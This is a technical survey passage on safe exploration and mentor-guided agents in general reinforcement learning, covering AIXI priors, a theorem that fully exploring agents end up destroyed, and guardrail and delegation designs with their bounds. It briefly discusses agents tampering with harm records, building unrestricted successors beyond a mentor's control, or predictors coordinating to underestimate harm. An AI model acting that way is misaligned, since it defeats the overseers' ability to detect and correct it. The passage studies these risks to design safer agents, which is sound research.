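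Inq also needs a bounded effective horizon. Its prediction error goes to zero over any fixed number of steps, but not necessarily over a horizon that grows as the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

Exploring for information works well in small problems. Cohen and colleagues ran approximate versions of the agents in grid worlds, where each agent looked for a cell that dispenses reward. Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 by 10 grid, and better than Thompson sampling on a 20 by 20 grid. The experiments did not test how the agents behave where exploration can do permanent harm.

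### AIXI and the influence of initial beliefs

AIXI has no separate exploration rule. It explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Hutter conjectured that this would be enough for weak optimality, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example in the 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows how this happens. An agent with discount factor 0.9 chooses between action 0, which always pays ½, and action 1, which pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability ½ to the hypothesis that action 1 never pays, and probability $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each starting step $i=0,1,2,\dots$

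At step 0, the probability that action 1 already pays is ¼. If it does, the agent can collect 1 forever, and if not, it loses one step and returns to action 0. Trying action 1 once is therefore worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability that action 1 never pays to 102/103. Even if we assume that the agent would get the maximum value under all the remaining hypotheses, a further try is worth at most

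$$\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Choosing action 0 teaches the agent nothing, so the comparison never changes and it never explores again.

The same bound applies after a failed try at any step from 9 onwards. If the agent's last try was at step 10 and action 1 starts to yield reward at step 20, the agent loses 4,990 units of reward over 10,000 steps (own calculation), even though it acted correctly given its initial beliefs.

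For almost any computable policy $\pi$, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*, a set of initial beliefs that makes AIXI follow $\pi$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, after which the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives relative weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ to $\xi$.

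As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same observations, so their weights stay the same. Departing from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because it leads to Hell in $\nu$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as the policy's expected value under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this construction can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

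If the agent's objective ends at a fixed step $m$, the result is stronger. For any policy, computable or not, some initial beliefs make AIXI follow that policy for its entire lifetime. There is also an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal. It scrambles the agent's actions with all possible $m$-bit strings in equal proportion, so on average the choice of actions doesn't affect the first $m$ observations and rewards. This construction depends on $m$, so the proof fails for a longer lifetime with the same prior.

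A designer might try to exclude such priors as unnatural. A universal prior depends on a choice of programming language and gives more weight to shorter programs in that language. The designer could therefore accept only languages that can run programs from a standard language with a short translator. For the indifference prior, this translator takes up to $m$ bits, so the rule would exclude this prior for long lifetimes. The dogmatic prior's translator needs only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. A translator in the other direction is also short if $\pi$ is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the rule only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language.

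Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of programming language. When a predictor uses a universal prior on a deterministic sequence of bits, the number of errors it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and changing the language changes that length by at most a constant. The predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas AIXI does not observe what would have followed the actions it did not take. But even for prediction, if the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, the bound does not rule out an error at every one of the first $m$ steps.

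Leike and Hutter identify one class of environments in which a bad prior does not prevent optimality in the limit. In ergodic MDPs whose effective horizon grows without limit, the agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs is strongly asymptotically optimal. In general environments, the usual remedy for a bad prior is still to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of multi-agent learning, recommends Thompson sampling for this and cites the 2016 result, which gives no convergence rate.

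### Exploring until destruction

Adding exploration has a drawback, according to the main theorem of a 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues. The theorem applies to any event, but they have the agent's destruction in mind. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the proof works for any definition. The theorem for strongly optimal agents has three premises.

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance.
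2. The true environment satisfies the *No Heaven* assumption: with probability 1, the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its effective horizon.
3. Destruction remains accessible. Some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often in which a particular computable policy, followed for $k$ steps, would destroy the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

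Cohen and colleagues derive a "try everything" lemma from the first two premises. Under this lemma, in any recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often, the agent must carry out every computable course of action of any fixed length infinitely often.

Suppose instead that it tries some course of action exactly five times and then never again. Consider an imagined environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth try and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. This environment is computable if the true one is, so the agent's guarantee covers it. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it cannot tell the two environments apart, and by the No Heaven assumption its value stays below 1 in both. In the imagined environment, however, a value of 1 is available every time the situation recurs. The value gap does not go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. (For courses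 of action longer than one step, the proof applies this argument repeatedly, adding a step each time.)

The theorem then follows in a few lines. If destruction remains accessible, the agent carries out the destructive policy infinitely often. Each completed try that does not overlap with an earlier one leaves it with at most a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of survival, so

$$\Pr[\text{survival}]\le(1-\varepsilon)^{\text{number of tries}},$$

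which goes to zero. With probability 1, the agent is therefore destroyed or destruction becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the same argument works if the dangerous situation recurs in a positive fraction of all steps.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it can no longer reach destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it became unable to destroy itself. They do not apply the word to a chess program, which could never destroy itself. Being unable to reach destruction can therefore be harmless in a narrow setting, and designers may even want to ensure this by building an enclosure with nothing lethal in it.

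The No Heaven assumption is easier to question, because an agent could stop exploring if its operators decided to give it near-maximal reward forever and it could recognise this. But its policy would then be fixed, and Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in environments that violate the assumption.

Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps when the environment has them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but Cohen and colleagues show that it also leads to the agent being destroyed or incapacitated. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight. Never trying might have meant missing something wonderful forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump. They conclude that AIXI, which stops exploring, looks reasonable by comparison, and they propose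 an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

However, the lemma sets no minimum rate for the tries. Suppose each try has exactly a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, and nothing else can destroy it. The table shows the agent's chance of survival under three schedules, each with infinitely many tries (own calculation).

| Steps at which the agent tries | Survival to step 10,000 | Survival to step 1,000,000 | Survival forever |
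|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 87% | 82% | 0% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| $10^{10}, 10^{20}, 10^{30}$, … | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Strong optimality also allows late tries. Under geometric discounting, an agent that follows a safe routine for $N$ steps and then runs Inq from the start is still strongly optimal, because an arbitrary beginning does not affect a limit. For any run length $T$, choosing $N\ge T$ gives an agent that takes no exploratory risk during the run. The destruction theorem is therefore a limit result. It rules out any useful all-time guarantee against destruction for an asymptotically optimal agent that meets its premises, but it is compatible with a fixed-length guarantee for every $T$, if designers know a routine that is safe for that long (own argument).

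### Finite bounds for smaller classes

Designers can bound the number of mistakes an agent makes if they can narrow down the possible environments in advance. The simplest such bound is in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012). The agent is given $N$ deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. It assumes it is in the one where it could achieve the highest value, follows the best policy for that environment, and chooses again only when an observation contradicts the assumption.

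While the assumption survives, the agent gets what it was promised, and no policy could get more in the true environment. It can therefore be more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum only during the last effective horizon before a contradiction, and each contradiction eliminates at least one environment. In terms of normalised value, the number of bad steps is at most

$$\frac{N\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

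With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 461 steps per environment, so the bound is informative for a run of 10,000 steps if there are at most 21 candidates (own calculation). Stochastic environments are harder because an unlikely observation does not refute a hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter's agent for finite classes of such environments discards hypotheses whose probability falls too far below that of the best one. They prove only that, with a probability the designer can set close to 1, the agent eventually gets within any given tolerance of the optimum and stays there.

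*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives the missing bound for stochastic environments. Its algorithm, MERL, keeps a list of plausible environments and looks for the policy where two of them differ most in the future reward they predict. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon, compares the total reward with both predictions, and removes an environment once its accumulated errors are too large. If the difference is small, MERL acts optimally for one of the plausible environments. It compares total rewards because the same situation may never occur twice in a general environment, so the agent cannot estimate probabilities by counting.

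With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps on which MERL is more than $\varepsilon$ from optimal grows at most as $N/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's formula has $(1-\gamma)^3$ because it does not normalise the value.) For $N=2$ environments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this expression equals 20,000, but with the constants from the proof and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 17 trillion steps (own calculation). The constants are probably far from the best possible, but a matching lower bound shows that, for some classes of environments, no algorithm can improve on the expression by more than logarithmic factors.

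The method extends to infinite classes that are *compact*, meaning here that finitely many groups of environments with nearly equal values cover the whole class. The number of groups then replaces $N$. The class of all computable environments is not compact, and Lattimore and colleagues point out that no agent has a finite bound that covers the whole class.

Inq's theorem is compatible with this. In each computable environment, Inq takes at most some fixed number of bad steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, but no single number works for all computable environments (own argument).

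Neither kind of mistake bound protects the agent from traps. The Heaven or Hell problem has only two environments, both deterministic, so both algorithms apply, and each sends the agent through one of the doors. If that door leads to Hell, the agent has made exactly one bad choice and acts optimally from then on, so it stays well within both bounds even though it loses all its reward. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some classes of environments the algorithm with the fewest bad steps would jump straight into a trap, and they blame the criterion for this.

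Sublinear regret does penalise traps, but it requires the *recoverability* assumption of Leike and colleagues. This assumption says that if an agent follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the optimal one, its expected value from that point approaches, as $t$ grows, what it would have been had the agent acted optimally all along. Under this assumption, every agent whose expected value gap goes to zero has sublinear regret, provided the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

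In a finite MDP where the agent can always return to good states, recoverability holds if the horizon grows without limit, because returning then takes up a shrinking share of the horizon. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which satisfy both requirements on the horizon. With these weights, the one-percent horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000 (own calculation).

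Suppose the agent can enter a state from which it takes 20,000 unrewarded steps to return. The value lost during the return, as a share of the value the agent could otherwise have had, goes to zero over time, so the environment is recoverable. But that share falls below 10 percent only after about 9 billion steps (own calculation). The theorem also gives no rate for the regret.

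## Cautious agents with a mentor: safety for the whole run, performance in the limit

If the premises of the destruction theorem hold, an agent that explores enough to be optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Some agents avoid this by leaving exploration to a mentor and aiming only to do at least as well as the mentor. The mentor can be a person or a program that operators already trust, and need not be close to optimal or able to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take a very dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, but may still not see the danger when an agent starts on it.

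### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues call their agent Mentee. It assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and to the policies its mentor might follow. On most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward under these beliefs, and on the rest it defers to the mentor.

The chance of deferring depends on how much the agent expects to learn. For each length $m$, Mentee estimates the information it would gain, about both the environment and the mentor, from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. It multiplies this estimate by $\eta/m$, where $\eta$ is a constant, and caps the result at 1. If $A_m$ is the average of the latest $m$ results for that length, the agent defers with probability

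$$\theta_t=\frac{A_1}{1\cdot2}+\frac{A_2}{2\cdot3}+\frac{A_3}{3\cdot4}+\cdots$$

The weights add up to 1, so $\theta_t$ never exceeds 1. Because $A_m$ includes older estimates, a promising stretch of $m$ steps keeps its influence until the stretch is over.

Suppose $\theta_t$ were above some fixed level at infinitely many steps. Then the expected gain would also exceed some fixed level infinitely often, and in a fixed fraction of those cases the mentor would act for all $m$ steps. Mentee's total expected information gain would therefore be infinite, which is impossible because its initial beliefs, like those of BayesExp, have finite entropy. So $\theta_t$ goes to zero with probability 1.

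As with Inq, the proof gives a bound for the whole run but no useful rate. With 100 equally likely environments, 100 equally likely mentor policies and $\eta=0.1$, the squares of the one-step term ($m=1$) have an expected sum of at most 4,605. This term never exceeds ½, so its squares can add up to at most 2,500 over 10,000 steps. The agent could therefore defer at least half the time throughout such a run without violating the bound (own calculation).

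The performance theorem requires a bounded effective horizon. With probability 1, any shortfall in Mentee's value relative to the mentor's goes to zero, and Mentee may also do better than the mentor. Mentee's predictions about what happens under the mentor become accurate, since otherwise there would still be something to learn, and its predictions about its own policy become accurate too. Mentee picks the policy that looks best, so it cannot keep choosing one that is clearly worse than the mentor's.

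As with asymptotic optimality, falling into a trap does not count against the agent, because the theorem compares Mentee with a mentor placed in the same trap. Plaut and colleagues say such results define regret relative to prior errors. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Between deferrals, Mentee maximises reward using beliefs that may generalise badly, which can lead it into a destructive state even when it isn't exploring.

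The experiment with Mentee used a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learners explored until they fell into traps.

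Mentee deferred on 6.7 percent of its steps, far less often than the theory allows. Its prior assigned equal probability to $15^{100}$ mentor policies, so the budget for its one-step term exceeds $10^{118}$ (own calculation). The experiment did not include a mentor who sometimes makes mistakes.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that is also cautious when it acts on its own. It selects its models of the world in order of current probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a parameter $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

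Suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent. An untried plan has value 0.9 in A and B but 0 in C, and the usual routine has value 0.5 in all three. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent considers only A and B and adopts the plan. With $\beta=0.99$, it must also consider C, so it keeps to the routine.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities. It calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, an apparent advantage of 0.2 leads to deferral 10 percent of the time (own calculation). The agent also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero for every policy. This happens only finitely often because true rewards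 must stay above some positive number.

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that a program can detect from the history and the latest action. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that copies the true environment until $E$ happens and pays nothing from then on, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its initial probability. Then

$$\Pr\big[\exists t:\ \text{the agent itself makes } E \text{ happen for the first time at step } t\big]\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

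The proof combines three facts.

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the true environment make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant.
2. By the argument about the gambler in a fair game, the probability of the true environment ever falls to a fraction $\delta$ of its initial value with probability at most $\delta$. The same therefore holds for $\mu_E$ as long as $E$ has not happened.
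3. While $\mu_E$ has a probability above $1-\beta$, it is among the models the agent considers. An action that triggers $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

This is an all-time guarantee, and $\beta$ does not depend on the run's length.

The events it covers depend on the class of models, which Cohen and Hutter define by limits on computing time and memory. If the class contains every model that runs in polynomial time, $E$ can be any event that a polynomial-time program detects. Designers do not have to know that program or be able to describe the event. But they need a $\beta$ high enough for that event, and no single value is high enough for the whole class. The initial probabilities sum to 1, so the bound is below 1 for fewer than $1/(1-\beta)$ models $\mu_E$. For $\beta=0.99$, that is fewer than 100 (own calculation).

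The theorem is also limited to events that an action triggers. Suppose $E$ is "the last observation showed an explosion". Once the agent observes the explosion, $E$ holds whatever it does next, so it defers, and $E$ counts as the mentor's doing under the theorem even if the agent's previous action caused the explosion. The theorem gives real protection only if $E$ is the dangerous action itself, such as opening a valve under high pressure (own argument). Even then, it covers only the first occurrence, because once the mentor has triggered $E$ and rewards have continued, the agent has evidence against $\mu_E$.

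### What follows for a run of length $T$

Suppose $\beta$ is high enough that the bound for some catastrophe $E$ is 1 percent. Because the bound covers all time, the probability that the agent itself has caused $E$ for the first time by step $T$ is at most 1 percent for every $T$. If the mentor never causes $E$, the bound limits the total probability of $E$.

The performance half consists of two limit guarantees: the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof assumes that a gap recurs infinitely often and derives a contradiction, without giving a step by which the gap closes. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but knew of none for agents in general environments except for predictions about the agent's own policy. (Mentor algorithms with explicit rates exist for narrower classes of environments.)

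We therefore cannot conclude that by step 10,000 the agent has learned anything or asks for help less often. All three theorems still hold if the mentor chooses every action up to that step and the pessimistic agent starts afterwards (own argument). Slow learning reduces reward and takes more of the mentor's time, but it does not weaken the safety bound.

The safety bound can require extreme caution. If the program for $\mu_E$ is 100 bits long and each bit halves the initial probability, a 1 percent bound requires $1-\beta$ to be below $10^{-32}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and starting the agent with the resulting beliefs, which can greatly raise the probability of the true environment. But no observation before $E$ can make $\mu_E$ more likely relative to the true environment. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, the probability of $\mu_E$ never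 exceeds about one in a million before $E$ happens, so $1-\beta$ must be about $10^{-8}$ or smaller however long the mentor acts (own calculation).

### The premises

The proof tracks the probability of the true environment, so that environment must be in the class of environments the agent considers. This is a mild assumption if the class includes all computable environments, but then calculating the probabilities is intractable. A small class makes the calculation easier but the assumption less plausible.

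Planning is a separate obstacle, because Cohen and Hutter's algorithm evaluates every possible future within one effective horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerance of one percent, there are $8^{459}$ such futures, more than $10^{414}$ (own calculation). They say that the agent is tractable only for very simple classes, and hope that approximations will preserve its caution.

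One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows that assuming a safe mentor is a stronger premise than it looks. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99 percent certain that the choices favour heads. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would have a small probability. Under the pessimistic agent, $E$ has probability 1 for every $\beta$, because the agent has to choose heads more than half the time to match the mentor's value.

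The safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably does not make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The mentor therefore probably makes it, after the agent has skewed the record (own argument). A mentor who is safe when acting alone may then not be safe enough, because the mentor has to avoid $E$ from any history the agent might hand over.

An agent that imitates its mentor instead of pursuing reward avoids this drift. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that considers several plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks the mentor. For example, if one model gives heads a probability of ⅔ and tails ⅓, and another does the reverse, the imitator picks heads and tails with probability ⅓ each and asks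 with the remaining ⅓.

They prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout. The rate of queries goes to zero. In a toy example, the imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator and learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Three in eight steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4 percent of those steps (own calculation).

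An imitator can't be expected to outperform its demonstrator, but it can serve as a reference that a reward-seeking agent must stay close to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a weak reference, because the agent can exploit unusual actions that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out. If the imitator is pessimistic enough, staying close to it constrains the agent at least as much as staying close to the demonstrator would.

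### Golden Handcuffs and an explicit rate

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design with a performance bound for each $T$. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible. Once it expects high rewards, it could, by its beliefs, lose much more than it could gain by trying something new.

The mentor takes over for one step whenever the best expected value is −1 or lower. With $L=1{,}000{,}000$, this happens if the agent assigns a probability of about 2 in a million to rewards being $-L$ from now on (own calculation). The mentor also takes over at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

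The safety result holds for the whole run, with no error probability. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects $E$. If $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$ for some constant $C$, the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor has. Its initial beliefs give some weight to every program, including one that gives reward $-L$ forever once $E$ happens. If that program is short, it gets enough weight to bring the expected value below −1. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one does not depend on the complexity of the true environment.

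The theorem also applies to repeated events. If $L$ is a thousand times the required minimum, the agent itself causes none of the first 36 occurrences of $E$ (own calculation).

The performance theorem bounds the expected sum, over the first $T$ steps, of the squared gap between the best mentor's value and the agent's. It leaves out mentors that the agent rarely samples. The same agent satisfies the bound at every $T$, and the bound grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average gap goes to zero. As with Mentee, each comparison starts from the agent's own history, so the bound does not count the loss from falling into a trap.

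The bound is uninformative for runs of realistic length. No gap exceeds 1, so the sum can never be more than $T$. But one term of the bound is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, which for $L=2^{20}$ is larger than $T$ until $T$ reaches about $3\times10^{38}$ (own calculation).

Mentors also choose most of the actions early on. With $\gamma=0.99$, a random takeover around step 10,000 lasts about 154 steps, and the agent then acts for about 20 steps on average before the next one. Mentors therefore choose about 88 percent of the actions at that stage, and their share drops below half only after about 20 million steps (own calculation).

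Raising $L$ increases their share further. "Step $t$ has arrived" is an event, and for any $t$ up to 10,000 its description takes at most about 21 bits plus a constant. If $L$ is large enough to cover all catastrophes somewhat more complex than this, the agent treats each of the first 10,000 steps as unprecedented and hands it to a mentor. The guarantee still holds for a run of that length, but only because the agent never acts (own argument).

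Ebtekar and Cohen mention further limitations. The agent is not computable. It avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, so it cannot be the first to achieve a result that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be powerless to stop that successor.

### Bounds on the harm of each action

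A similar argument applies when a separate program guards an agent that was not designed to be cautious, estimating the harm of each proposed action and blocking those that seem too risky. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct expert's, whereas a majority vote can be wrong.

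To avoid considering every far-fetched theory, the program ranks theories by their current probability and keeps those whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of all theories ranked at least as high. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept. This holds for all steps and all proposed actions at once. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule also works, but only from some unspecified step onwards.

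The estimates are valid for the whole run, but the risks of individual actions still accumulate. Bengio and colleagues note that if each action has a 0.1 chance of harm, a 25-step episode has about a 0.93 chance of harm. If the program blocks every action whose estimated risk at step $t$ exceeds $C_t$, the probability that harm ever occurs is at most $\delta+\sum_t C_t$ (own argument). Setting $C_t=0.006/t^2$ keeps this bound below $\delta+0.01$, but $C_t$ soon becomes so small that a program that overestimates risk may block almost every action.

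Overestimation was already a problem in their experiment. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was close to 1. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over all theories, and sometimes worse. For 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005, since there were 1,024 equally likely theories (own calculation).

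Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded" make the same predictions until the recording fails, so the program probably keeps both if $\alpha$ is small enough. If tampering itself counts as harm, the program can then block the first attempt, for the same reason that the pessimistic agent avoids the first occurrence of $E$.

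*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts but does not pursue goals, as a guardrail of this kind for other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examine whether training would produce such a predictor. They bound the probability that training yields a predictor whose use carries a risk of harm above a set threshold, even behind a guardrail.

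A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper gives plausibility arguments that such predictors are rare among those that training could start from, and it requires that training never reward a prediction for its consequences. The bound depends on this rarity and on assumptions about how training proceeds.

It also measures harm by the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign given the training data, and these may differ from the true probabilities. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or limited computing power. If the data contain no hint of a trap, an agent could therefore enter it at the first step without contradicting the theorem.

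## Catastrophe bounds that depend on the length of the run

The theorems about Mentee and the pessimistic agent don't specify a time step by which either agent can manage without its mentor. For narrower classes of environments, theorists have proved explicit bounds on the agent's loss and the number of times it asks for help, but designers have to tune the agent to the length of the run to get these bounds.

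### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies an agent in a finite MDP that may contain traps. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor. The advisor is "sane" if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, and it takes a nearly optimal action with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. An advisor that chooses at random among the safe actions qualifies. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would be safe, but its regret could stay high.

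The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's policy. It then repeats the following routine.

1. At the start of each interval of $m$ steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and adopts the policy that is optimal if the hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it consults all the hypotheses that it has not discarded. If every one of them gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
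3. After each step, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold $\eta$.

The agent does not need a description of the traps, because a sane advisor never enters one, so any action the advisor might take is safe. As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it takes only safe actions. The rule for discarding hypotheses allows the agent to take calculated risks. Without that rule, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep it delegating.

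Kosoy's 2019 paper bounds the regret, averaged over the hypotheses, by a constant times

$$\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta^2}\left(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much a recoverable error can cost. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and the second the cost of changing policy between intervals. The third is the reward lost by acting on false hypotheses, and the fourth comes from delegation. If $\eta=(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $m=(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, which is the rate in both papers.

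Entering a trap counts in full towards this regret, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, a bound of 1 percent requires $1-\gamma=10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a one-percent effective horizon of about 460 million steps. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the bound is 10 percent. For ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\bar t=9$, the worst-case bound has an extra factor of about 129, so keeping it at 1 percent requires raising $1/(1-\gamma)$ from $10^8$ to about $3\times10^{16}$ (own calculation). This excludes a further constant whose value the paper does not give.

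For a fixed $\eta$, the bound on the agent's risk of entering a trap does not grow with the length of the run (own argument). The agent can enter a trap only after discarding the true hypothesis, and Kosoy's proof shows that the probability of ever discarding it is at most $(N-1)\eta$, averaged over the $N$ hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and $\eta=0.001$, the average risk is at most 0.9 percent, and the risk in the worst of the ten environments is at most 9 percent. The proof also limits the expected number of delegations over the agent's whole life, to about 61,000 if $\varepsilon=0.1$ (own calculation). The agent could therefore delegate every step of a 10,000-step run without exceeding the limit.

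A lower $\eta$ makes the agent safer but makes it delegate more. The best $\eta$ falls as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which led a commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* to write that "the more long-term the plan is, the more cautious the AI becomes".

A step in one proof discards all states that the agent cannot reach from the start. Michael Cohen objected in a comment on the 2017 post that this seemed to limit the result to ergodic MDPs. But the step keeps traps such as Hell, which an agent can reach from the start, and the proof does not require a way back.

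The assumption about the advisor is a more serious limitation. Kosoy calls it unrealistic for humans and notes that it rules out using the agent against catastrophes the advisor cannot already avoid. Even a very rare lapse would matter, because the agent's check accepts any action the advisor takes with positive probability. If the advisor took an action that led into a trap once in a million steps, the agent would treat that action as safe and could take it whenever a false hypothesis recommended it (own argument).

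### Survival as the objective

An agent that must list its hypotheses in advance is of little use where it never meets the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list with a notion of similarity between situations. At each of $T$ steps, their agent observes an input $x_t$, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either takes an action $a_t$ or asks its mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before.

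The product of the payoffs is then the probability of getting through the whole run, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t).$$

If the mentor is perfectly safe, the expected regret is the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe during the run. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

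The similarity assumption, called *local generalisation*, limits the harm of copying what the mentor did in a similar situation. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

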